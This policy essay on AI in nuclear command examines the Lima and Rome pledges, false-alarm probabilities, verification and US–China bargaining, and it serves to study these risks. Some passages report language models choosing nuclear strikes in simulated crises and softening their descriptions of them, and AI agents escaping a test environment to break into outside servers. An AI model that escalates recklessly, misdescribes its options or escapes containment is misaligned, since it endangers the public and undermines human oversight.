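Comparing the Geneva talks with the agreement between Biden and Xi is somewhat unfair, because Biden and Xi only had to agree on a sentence with no legal force. The closest equivalent in Geneva is the principle of human responsibility, which the United States, Russia and China had all accepted by 2019. A binding treaty on nuclear command would probably have failed too, given how much each country hides about its system. But legal force does not fully explain what happened in November 2026, because Russia still refused to let the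 text mention prohibitions or restrictions after the promise of a binding treaty had been removed.

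## What the pledges leave out: AI in warning and advice, and proof of compliance

The Lima sentence does not cover the information behind a launch decision, and software could process that information at every stage. In a crisis, satellites might take far more pictures than analysts can look at, so a program could pick out the hundred that seem most important. A language model could condense the analysts' notes for the president's staff. Another program could merge data from heat sensors and radars and put the probability of an attack at 97 percent, and planning software could propose three possible strikes. An officer would sign off on the output at each stage, and then the president would decide.

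Those officers might catch a false statement if they have time, but they are much less likely to notice an omission. If picture number 101 showed the other side's missile crews standing down, nobody in the chain would know it existed. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, sees a similar danger in how commanders choose a response. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will get a menu of options from an algorithm and overlook more creative ways out.

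The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes that, at a minimum, leaders in such cases should know which assessments come from AI, be able to question the AI's assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Of these conditions, the Lima sentence covers only the authority to disregard AI.

### What is publicly known about AI in nuclear systems

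The United States publishes the most about how its nuclear forces use AI. In March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help it interpret large streams of data (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). A year earlier, his predecessor had said only that the command would use AI. But "mission" covers planning and intelligence as well as warning, so the statement doesn't show that AI helps to judge whether an attack is real.

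*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) draws on official documents, technical journals, and media and industry reports for more detail. Most of the American uses it lists, some of them only probable, have little to do with briefing a president. They include diagnostics for communications equipment, maintenance and planning for B-52 bombers, and management of the warhead stockpile.

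Saalman ranks China a distant second in openness. Chinese official documents give principles but few operational details, so her evidence comes mostly from secondary sources. This evidence suggests that China has used AI to improve situational awareness and decision-making in radars, early-warning platforms and bombers. Such reports can show that a radar uses AI without showing how much officers rely on it. Saalman also cites an American study's conclusion that, in a nuclear war, orders would probably go from the Central Military Commission straight to the launch units. If so, few people would be in a position to stop a launch based on a mistaken assessment in Beijing.

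The public evidence is thinnest on Russia, and it hardly supports Kimball's claim that the Russian military, like the American and Chinese militaries, is racing to bring AI into nuclear command. Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, a study of Russian ideas about deterrence, expressly makes no claim about what Russia has installed. She is concerned that Russia and the West mean different things by deterrence. Russian strategists have a tradition of coercive signals and early escalation, and software built on Western assumptions might wrongly classify such a signal as preparation for an attack, even when working exactly as its designers intended.

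### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

Even a very good warning system can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000. The warning system detects 99 percent of attacks, and in a year without an attack it has a 1 in 100 chance of raising a false alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

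P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

Over 10,000 such years, there would be ten attacks and about a hundred false alarms. So about ten of every eleven alarms would be false, even though the system is almost always right.

We can now add a human check to the example, in two versions. In the first, officers have evidence of their own, such as a separate radar that the AI does not use. They confirm 95 percent of real attacks and mistakenly confirm 5 percent of false alarms. In the second, they see only the AI's output. A false alarm looks the same to them as a real attack, so they confirm 95 percent of both.

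| Over 10,000 years | Real attacks reported to the leader | False alarms reported to the leader | Chance that a reported attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human check | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Officers with independent evidence | 9.4 | 5 | 65% |
| Officers who see only the AI's output | 9.4 | 95 | 9% |

The officers in the last row add almost no safety. They may even do harm, because a leader will probably trust a warning more after hearing that experienced officers have confirmed it.

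The answer also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If leaders in a very tense year put that chance at 1 in 20, the same alarm is 84 percent likely to be real. That is reasonable if their estimate is sound. But if they based it on intelligence that AI had selected and summarized, an AI error that raised the estimate would make a false alarm more convincing, even if the warning system had not changed.

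### The false alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he was far from certain. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off clouds as the heat of rocket engines. Su and colleagues describe Oko as partly automated and use the case to show the danger of relying on immature or poorly tested systems.

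David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* that Petrov distrusted the new system and thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars also showed nothing. He was therefore much more like the officers with independent evidence than those who see only the AI's output, although some of his evidence was just general knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin.

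It is hard to know whether modern software would have helped him. A program that combined the satellite and radar data might have lowered its estimate of the likelihood of an attack because the radars detected nothing. It might also have shown him a single number and hidden the conflicting readings.

Petrov's reasoning was also risky. An officer who dismisses a warning of five missiles because five seems too few would also dismiss a real attack with five missiles. Su and colleagues note that the fear of missing an attack can push governments toward wider and faster use of AI, just as false alarms are a reason for caution. One success doesn't show how often officers judge warnings correctly. Zatsepina points out that the known incidents may be a small fraction of the total, since governments keep so much of this history secret.

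### Could AI reduce error?

If better software cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 a year while detecting just as many attacks, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 9 to 50 percent. No human check in the table prevents as many false alarms without missing some attacks.

Several experts expect such improvements. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report arguing that better reconnaissance could give distrustful rivals more credible information about each other, and a 2022 paper by a scholar at Dalian Maritime University who thought AI could make early warning more reliable. Zatsepina reviews similar Western arguments, including the idea that leaders could use AI simulations to practice for crises. She rejects them under present conditions because they depend on transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust. Her objection seems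 right for uses that require cooperation, such as checking compliance with arms control, but less so for early warning, because a country can fix its own false alarms without trusting its rivals.

It is harder to show that the software is better. Ten years without a false alarm would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that a warning system's false-alarm rate is below about 0.3 a year. Showing that the rate is below one per 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years without a false alarm. Engineers can run simulations instead, but those include only the faults that somebody thought of, and probably nobody had thought of the one that caused the 1979 false alarm, a training tape in the wrong computer.

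*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists conditions that make a use of AI less risky, including low stakes, time for people to review the output, a clear way to tell whether the output was right, and the ability to carry on without the AI. Predicting when a missile part will fail does well on all of these, while judging whether an attack is under way does badly on the first three. The article also suggests uses that would strengthen human control, such as recognizing authorized staff by their gait, or flagging for human review any signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable.

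### Experiments on trust in AI

Whether officers would approve whatever the software reports is partly a question of psychology. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and people's self-confidence also mattered.

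The result suggests that a short course on AI could make an officer more prone to automation bias, which is a problem for governments that offer training as a safeguard. But the participants were ordinary adults taking a survey, with no military training and no lives at stake. The study is better evidence that trust varies with experience than of how often a warning crew would defer to a machine.

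### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have tested how language models themselves behave in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model play the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, the models could choose among 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear strikes. The team tested five models in three situations, one of which began without conflict, and ran each combination ten times.

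GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in roughly 0.2 percent of their actions, which for GPT-3.5 still meant about one strike per game. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear strikes about 7 percent of the time and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." All five models built up their armed forces, even in the situation that began peacefully.

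Rivera and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, and the models they tested are now very old. The study is still useful as an early sign that training makes a large difference, since the same underlying model behaved very differently with and without it.

In the more recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modeled on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to imitate an accident or a misunderstanding.

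At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Claude used them in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme before the accident rule raised its choice to the maximum. When one side made a nuclear threat or carried out a nuclear strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

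GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between situations. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent of the games. Anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious. This matters for decision support because a nuclear alert leaves very little time to decide. GPT-5.2 also described one of its large nuclear attacks as "controlled" and "strictly limited", and a leader briefed in those words might not realize how drastic the option was.

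The study's design limits what we can conclude from these numbers. In Payne's game, the player who takes the more aggressive action generally gains territory, and gaining enough territory wins the game. Payne finds it puzzling and somewhat alarming that no model chose any of the eight available concessions, but this scoring probably explains part of that. Twenty-one games are also too few to give precise rates, as Payne acknowledges, and newer models have since replaced all three models tested.

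Neither study included human players for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers worded the scenario.

The most important missing experiment for the pledges would test how people respond to a model's advice in a nuclear crisis. Horowitz and Kahn studied people taking advice, but about aircraft. Rivera and colleagues and Payne studied models in nuclear crises, but without a person to accept or reject the models' advice. The models' own choices matter mainly as a guide to what they might advise a leader to do. The existing experiments cannot show whether a trained officer would be more likely to reject an aggressive recommendation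 at once or to come to see nuclear use as more normal after several calm, well-written briefings in a row.

### Why compliance is so hard to prove

In traditional arms control, each side could count much of what it was limiting, for example by using satellites to photograph missile silos or submarines under construction. Satellites cannot show what software a computer is running, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that inspectors on the ground would do little better. They would have to examine the code actually running on the computer, and a government determined to cheat could easily disguise what that code is for.

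Even if a government let inspectors in, they might have a complete copy of a machine-learning system and still not know how it would classify an unusual signal. Experts can at least try to trace how a conventional program gets from input to output, but a machine-learning system's behavior depends on a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot translate into rules. The system's owners could also install a different version the day after the inspectors left.

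No nuclear power is likely to allow this much access, because the information needed to prove that a system is safe would also help an enemy defeat it. Someone who understood how a warning system recognizes an attack could work out how to hide or fake one.

The article concludes that any agreement limiting AI in nuclear command would be fundamentally unverifiable. That is convincing for software, but a little too sweeping for a promise about people's role. A government could let foreign observers watch a launch exercise, describe its crews' duties, or show that launching a missile requires two officers to turn keys. This would be some evidence that humans control the last steps, but it would reveal very little about where the information in the leader's briefing came from, and nothing about a system like Perimeter, which is switched on only in a crisis.

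Some governments may also prefer to leave their rivals in doubt about human control. Payne mentions experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat can seem more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less chance to hold back. A leader who saw an advantage in this might affirm human control in public but refuse to demonstrate it.

### The Rome Declaration

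In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders, met near Rome and adopted *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons usually called the Rome Declaration. Much like the Lima sentence, it opposes letting an automated system make the final decision to launch. The signatories also want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, to preserve "meaningful human control".

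The declaration binds no government. It also does not define "reckless", and every nuclear power would surely call its own use of AI careful. The European Leadership Network considers the treaty a serious goal but expects negotiations to take a long time, and recommends starting with smaller steps that could support a treaty later. Most of these steps are already in the declaration or in Kimball's two texts.

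### Definitions, reports and tests

The easiest remedy is to agree on definitions. A European Leadership Network survey of Russian writing on the subject suggests adding AI terms to the glossary of nuclear terms that the P5 already share. Even "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) means different things in different countries. According to Su and colleagues, China uses it mainly for the software and applications in technical command systems, while the American definition also includes situational awareness, planning and decision-making. If both countries promised to keep AI out of NC3, the United States would apparently be giving up much more. A glossary would reveal such differences, but it would not show what either country has installed.

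Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools they use and the precautions they take. Saalman suggests a more practical starting point, which is to discuss particular functions, such as maintenance or route planning, instead of arguing about "human control" in general. Governments could do this because technical and industry reports already describe what AI does in many weapons. Other governments couldn't verify what a state told the expert group, and states would probably leave out their most sensitive uses. A false report would still carry some risk for the state that filed it, because a defector or a leaked document might later contradict it.

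Independent audits, which Kimball also recommends, would be more informative, but secrecy makes them difficult. National reviews largely avoid this problem. The Rome Declaration calls for "fail-safe reviews", in which each nuclear power looks for ways that someone could take control of its forces or manipulate them with AI. The European Leadership Network proposes that reviewers check whether anyone could corrupt the data, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process, and that they repeat the review as the technology changes. A government has good reason to conduct these reviews honestly, because an accident would hurt it too, but its rivals would have to take the results on trust.

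The numerical limit on accidental launch that Saltini and Pan propose could give such reviews a target. They accept that the exercise might fail but argue that it would still be worthwhile. If engineers could not estimate the risk with any confidence, governments would at least learn how little a promise of human control guarantees.

### Firebreaks and promises not to interfere

A "firebreak" is a barrier that stops a fault in one part of a system from spreading to another. Kimball proposes that AI used in early warning have no physical connection to the equipment that launches weapons. He would also ban AI from choosing targets, both in war plans drawn up in advance and during a nuclear war. The European Leadership Network supports layered barriers and cites a breach in which an AI agent made by the American company OpenAI escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. It treats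 the breach as evidence that assurances about a model's good behavior are not enough, but not as evidence that a language model could break into nuclear command.

Physical separation is probably the most reliable technical measure, since it works even if the software fails in a way nobody predicted. But it protects only against a machine that acts directly. In the example with the table, the AI can cause a launch without being connected to the missiles. It sends a false alarm to officers who have no other evidence, they confirm it, and the leader gives a valid order. Guarding against that error would require keeping some of the sensors, and the people who read them, separate from the AI.

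Other proposals deal with attacks from outside. An attacker could distort a warning system's output long before a crisis by corrupting its training data. The Rome Declaration calls on states to prevent cyber operations against nuclear command. The European Leadership Network's Russian survey points to a precedent in earlier treaties, in which Washington and Moscow promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of checking compliance. They could extend that promise to cover cyberattacks on nuclear command networks.

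Nuclear and conventional forces increasingly share networks. Kimball reports that the Pentagon plans to integrate their command systems, so a cyberattack meant to slow a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a related case where an AI system has authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, the other side may fear that it is about to lose its deterrent. None of the nuclear pledges would apply, because the AI is not part of nuclear command.

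A promise not to interfere would also be hard to enforce. Spies and saboteurs break into networks in much the same way, so a government that finds an intruder often cannot tell whether the aim was spying or sabotage. Still, the promise would give commanders a reason to leave certain networks off their target lists. Unlike most of the other remedies, it would protect a country from its rival's AI as well as its own.

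### More time to decide

The Rome Declaration also calls for nuclear powers to lower alert levels, allow more time for decisions and move away from launching on warning. These ideas are much older than modern AI. The European Leadership Network's advice centers on them because AI can make a crisis unfold faster and make it harder to tell a malfunction from manipulated data or a real attack.

The warning example shows how valuable extra time could be. After the alarm and the officers' independent confirmation, there was a 65 percent chance that the attack was real, so a leader who launched then would have about a one in three chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. With more time, the leader could wait for one more independent source, as accurate as the officers' evidence. The chance that the attack was real would rise to 97 percent if that source also indicated an attack, and fall to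 about 9 percent if it did not.

Waiting has risks, as the old dispute over silo missiles shows, and two countries that had lowered their alert levels might race to raise them again in a crisis. But extra time helps against a false alarm from any cause, whether a neural network, a training tape or sunlight on clouds. A government can also show outsiders that it has taken some of these measures, such as removing warheads from its missiles or closing its silos, without revealing its code.

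## Why rivals could agree on nuclear launch, and whether the reasons carry over

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither could check the other's command system. Governments usually struggle to make agreements they can't verify because each fears the other will cheat. Here cheating offered little reward, since neither country seems to have wanted a machine that orders nuclear launches. This explains much of why they could agree, and why most other limits on military AI, where cheating would offer more, are harder to reach.

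### What made the launch decision easy

A country whose weapons would survive a first strike doesn't need to fire within minutes, so it gives up little military advantage by promising to keep a person in charge of launch. Breaking the promise would also endanger its own leaders, because a mistaken launch would bring retaliation on their capital. Leaders don't face the same danger when a drone attacks the wrong truck and kills other people.

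Few governments were involved, and they own every nuclear weapon, so no company or militia could break the promise by itself. Both sides can recognize "using nuclear weapons" without a long definition. As far as outsiders know, both countries already complied, so neither had to cancel a program or retrain a crew.

Two other cases help show which of these six conditions matter. Mexico's 2025 UN resolution concerned the same weapons, owners and dangers as the Lima sentence, but its wider scope made the rule more burdensome and harder to define, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons meet almost none of the conditions.

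All six conditions also seem to hold for Russia, if the officers in Perimeter's bunker really decide whether to launch. Russia has affirmed the principle, but not jointly with any other government. The conditions seem to explain whether a government can accept a limit better than whether it will affirm one jointly with a rival. They also don't hold equally for every nuclear state. North Korea, for example, would gain much more from automatic retaliation than the United States would.

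None of the six conditions changed between the Woodside summit of 2023 and Lima, so something else must explain the timing. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between adversaries possible. States that had relied on an informal understanding may then hedge by making a lightly monitored agreement. Lima fits this quite well, because two months before Trump's return the two governments put into words what both already practiced. But a single case is a weak test of the argument, and the Lima sentence is hardly an arms control agreement.

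### Three kinds of bargain

Game theory can show why these conditions matter. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to automate some military task. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. If neither automates, each gets 10 points. A country that automates gains 1 point from the extra speed, but each country's automated system takes 3 points from both countries because it might start a war by accident. The American score comes first in each cell.

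| Harmony | China holds back | China automates |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 7, 8 |
| United States automates | 8, 7 | 5, 5 |

If China holds back from automating, the United States gets 10 points by holding back and 8 by automating. If China automates, the United States gets 7 by holding back and 5 by automating. The United States does better by holding back in both cases, and so does China, so neither country needs inspectors, and a promise to hold back mostly commits each to what it would do anyway.

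The launch decision probably belongs here, at least for these two countries. Perry World House notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own. American strategists had also rejected automatic launch for decades before anyone asked for a pledge, so there is evidence of preferences besides the agreement itself, which would be circular if used alone.

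A 4-point penalty now applies to a country that holds back while the other automates, because its slower forces are easier to beat.

| Assurance | China holds back | China automates |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 3, 8 |
| United States automates | 8, 3 | 5, 5 |

Holding back is now each country's best choice only if the other holds back too. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that China will. A believable promise from China can therefore change that decision. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence used the prisoner's dilemma to justify a nuclear pledge, but this game fits its argument better, because the commission assumed that neither side wanted automated launch.

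Finally, suppose that a country that automates alone can also exploit its lead, which is worth another 4 points.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China automates |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| United States automates | 12, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each country gains by automating whether or not the other does, so both end up with 5 points when they could have had 10 if neither automated. Trust does not solve the problem, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still gain 2 points by cheating.

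### Why inspectors may not be enough

The obvious remedy for a prisoner's dilemma is to monitor for cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, since a state can let others inspect it to show that it is complying. In their mathematical model, if monitoring had no side effects, some level of it would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

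But an inspector who can tell whether a base holds forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base. A workable deal must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned.

The prisoner's dilemma above can illustrate this. Suppose a cheater who gets caught ends up with 5 points, because the other country automates too, while one who escapes detection gets 12. Honest restraint is worth 10, so it is the better choice if the chance of detection is above about 29 percent. Now suppose the inspections also expose secrets, so that an inspecting country that broke the deal would get 5 points, plus 1 for every 10 percentage points in the chance of detection. It would keep the deal as long as that chance was no higher than 50 percent, so a chance between about 29 and 50 percent would work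 for both countries. If the inspections exposed twice as much, the maximum would fall to 25 percent, which is too low to deter cheating, so no level of inspection would work for both.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections it did allow could not convince Washington, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

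Between the world wars, governments limited their largest warships, which spies could count, but not their armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar importance, because a warship is large and looks nothing like a civilian ship. AI has the same disadvantage as cyber weapons because civilian and military programs can run on the same chips. Vaynman and Volpe note in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states do not want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses.

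Wider limits on AI are therefore most promising where each country can observe the other's compliance from outside, or where neither much wants to cheat. The table compares the launch decision with four possible extensions.

| | Nuclear launch | Autonomous attacks on nuclear command | Other AI-run cyberattacks | Sharing AI incidents | Limits on developing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little military value lost? | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | No |
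| Danger to the leaders themselves? | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if AI escapes control |
| Few actors? | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| State monopoly? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| An act that is easy to name? | Yes | Mostly | No | Not yet | No |
| Do both already comply? | Apparently | Probably | Unknown | No | No |
| Closest game | Harmony | Harmony | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance | Prisoner's dilemma |

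### Attacks on nuclear command networks

In September 2026, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which two participants in the unofficial US–China dialogue proposed ways to extend the Lima principle. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed an explicit red line against autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems, as AsiaOne reported.

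The promise of human control would probably be easiest to extend to cyberattacks on nuclear command networks. It is hard to see why either country would want software to choose such a target by itself. The victim might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack, and the attacker's own leaders would then face the consequences. A nuclear command network is also a fairly specific target, even if the systems connected to it are not. The main difference from launch is that other governments or private hackers could carry out such an attack, so the promise would not remove the whole danger.

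Both proposals would still allow a human to order the attack, which might frighten the victim just as much. A ban on all attacks against nuclear command, whoever orders them, would be more valuable but harder to get. Such a ban resembles an assurance game if both countries mainly want to protect their own forces, because each would give up the option only if it expected the other to do so. But if one country hopes to disable the other's nuclear forces in a war, as Chinese analysts fear the United States might, that country faces a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping nuclear and conventional networks separate would make the ban easier to accept, since commanders could then attack conventional forces without affecting nuclear ones.

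### Other AI-run cyberattacks

Sisson's rule also covers strategically important infrastructure, and Jiang wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Letting AI act without human approval has much more military value in attacks on these systems than in nuclear launch. An AI agent can search many networks at once and exploit a weakness before the defenders repair it, so a country that waited for approval at each step could lose much of the benefit.

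Attackers outside government can also carry out these attacks. A November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, describes attackers who used AI to break into water and power systems in several cities that year, with the attacks coming from several countries. Even if Washington and Beijing kept a strict promise to each other, both would still need fast defenses against everyone else.

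Those defenses also create a danger. Jiang describes a case in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. Neither government gains much from a war that begins this way, so they might be able to agree on a narrower rule that lets software block an intruder by itself but requires human approval to strike back inside a foreign network. That would be closer to an assurance game, because a government might accept the delay if it believed its rival had too.

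Neither country could easily check whether the other was following the narrower rule, but a government would still have some reason to follow it if it feared its own software might misread an intrusion. Governments would accept broad limits on cyberattacks only if that fear outweighed the advantage of speed, and there is little sign that it does.

### Sharing AI incidents

If both countries reported serious AI failures, each could learn from the other's accidents before repeating them. But a country that reported alone might mostly give its rival technical clues and material for propaganda. Routine sharing is therefore an assurance game, in which each country has good reason to report if it expects the other to do the same.

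Disclosing a safety failure can draw criticism from a rival country. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test of their hacking ability and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Qiushi*'s website soon cited the incident as an example of what can happen when the United States leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety. The criticism may be fair, but it would hardly encourage a Chinese company to disclose a similar failure.

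An urgent warning is different because a government whose AI had caused an accident would want its rival to know at once, whatever the rival had reported in the past. Getting an answer is harder than sending the warning. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days.

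*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) recommends direct channels between companies and researchers in the two countries for routine sharing. Keeping these exchanges private could reduce the risk of reports being used as propaganda. Starting with small reports would also help, since neither side would lose much if the other failed to reciprocate. But the companies are commercial rivals and would have to decide how to describe a failure without revealing how their models work.

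A serious accident might not make governments more willing to cooperate. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger says it is not obvious that the false alarms of the Cold War made governments much more open to arms control. The crises over Berlin and Cuba apparently did lead to new agreements, perhaps because they frightened the leaders themselves, while most false alarms frightened only a few officers.

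### Limits on AI that might escape human control

The most ambitious extension would slow or restrict the development of AI that people might not be able to control. Prominent voices in both countries now take this danger seriously. The *Qiushi* essay warns that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

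The warning is not isolated. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks that researchers at the American company Anthropic describe. But the essay does not call for slower development, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It blames the lack of progress on military AI on falling trust between major powers, and attributes much of that mistrust to countries that impose export controls and form exclusive groups.

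On the American side, Anthropic's chief executive called in September for improvements in AI to slow down so that work on safety can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei also writes that not building AI at all could leave it to "authoritarian powers". He thus accepts both the shared danger and the penalty for falling behind, which favor opposite choices in the payoff tables.

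*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for American legislation in November, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. A national law would not bind Chinese laboratories. An American company could tolerate the wait if its lead over them was longer than the delay, but a company with a smaller lead would want China to accept the same rule.

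OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on November 30, according to The Next Web. They want laboratories to agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The plan is for companies, but it could help supply something a US–China agreement lacks, a threshold that both governments could name.

The problem currently looks like a prisoner's dilemma. AI could bring military and economic advantages, private companies do most of the development, and an agreement would require the leading laboratories to change what they are doing. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) cites a Brookings analysis, according to which useful talks were possible "even if" China and the United States were unwilling to accept hard limits on capability.

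A larger shared danger could change this. Suppose each country's program takes 6 points from both countries instead of 3. In the prisoner's dilemma above, going ahead alone would then bring 9 points, less than the 10 from mutual restraint. If the rival had already gone ahead, following it would bring −1, while holding back would bring 0. Restraint would then be better whatever the rival did, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a harmony game.

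A government that took the *Qiushi* warning literally might therefore want to stop regardless of what its rival did. Neither government has stopped, which suggests that both think the danger is smaller or more distant, or that their own engineers can handle it. Evidence that persuaded both leaderships otherwise would probably do more to bring about an agreement than another promise of human control.

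Rivals' willingness to agree also depends on how much a lead is worth. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines an agreement under which Washington and Beijing would declare any AI training run above a certain amount of computation and let the other side monitor it. Neither would have to stop training, but each would have warning of what the other was building. Daley thinks this could appeal to both if neither expected a small lead to last. A country that expected a decisive and permanent advantage would not want to warn its rival.

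The small gap between American and Chinese AI models is an argument for such a deal. The Fudan report cites figures that put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. But leaders base their decisions partly on what they expect the next model to do, and a small gap can make a race seem more worth winning.

Training an AI model is easier to observe than most uses of AI. A large training run needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power and a building that satellites can find. Yet the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence work and military programs. An inspector who checked how a data center was used could learn how quickly the country could mobilize computing power and where its weak points were. Better methods can also let a small run produce a model as powerful as one from an older, larger run, so a fixed threshold for the size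 of a run would no longer reliably identify powerful models.

Daley adds that better monitoring can make agreement harder. AI could help inspectors find a forbidden run, but it could also extract more secrets from the data they collect. The inspected country would then provide less data, which would leave more doubt about compliance and give opponents of the deal a reason to demand stricter checks. Washington and Moscow also disagreed over inspections in 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven. They had other disagreements too, but the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

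Daley proposes designing monitoring that confirms compliance and reveals as little else as possible, and having experts from both countries test it before governments negotiate. Nobody knows yet whether such methods would work against a state determined to evade them. They would also have to work quickly, because a laboratory can copy a finished model before anyone discovers the violation.

### The case for building outward

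Supporters of wider agreements can argue that Washington and Beijing need not solve all of this at once. Sisson and Jiang start from the principle the presidents have already accepted, then move to related dangers. Perry World House doubts that the old model of superpower arms control can work for three large nuclear powers, so it is likewise looking for measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing and different kinds of American leaders could accept.

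Perry World House considers two common objections to AI agreements overstated. The first is that AI changes too fast for diplomacy, but armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so an agreement could still affect how they use it. The second is that private companies are too deeply involved, but their involvement also means that some standards and testing practices are already public, and so are easier to cite in an agreement than the methods of a secret military program. Both replies are more convincing for military procedures than for limits on development, because a new model can matter before any army has adopted it.

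An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, but that a shared interest is sometimes not enough.

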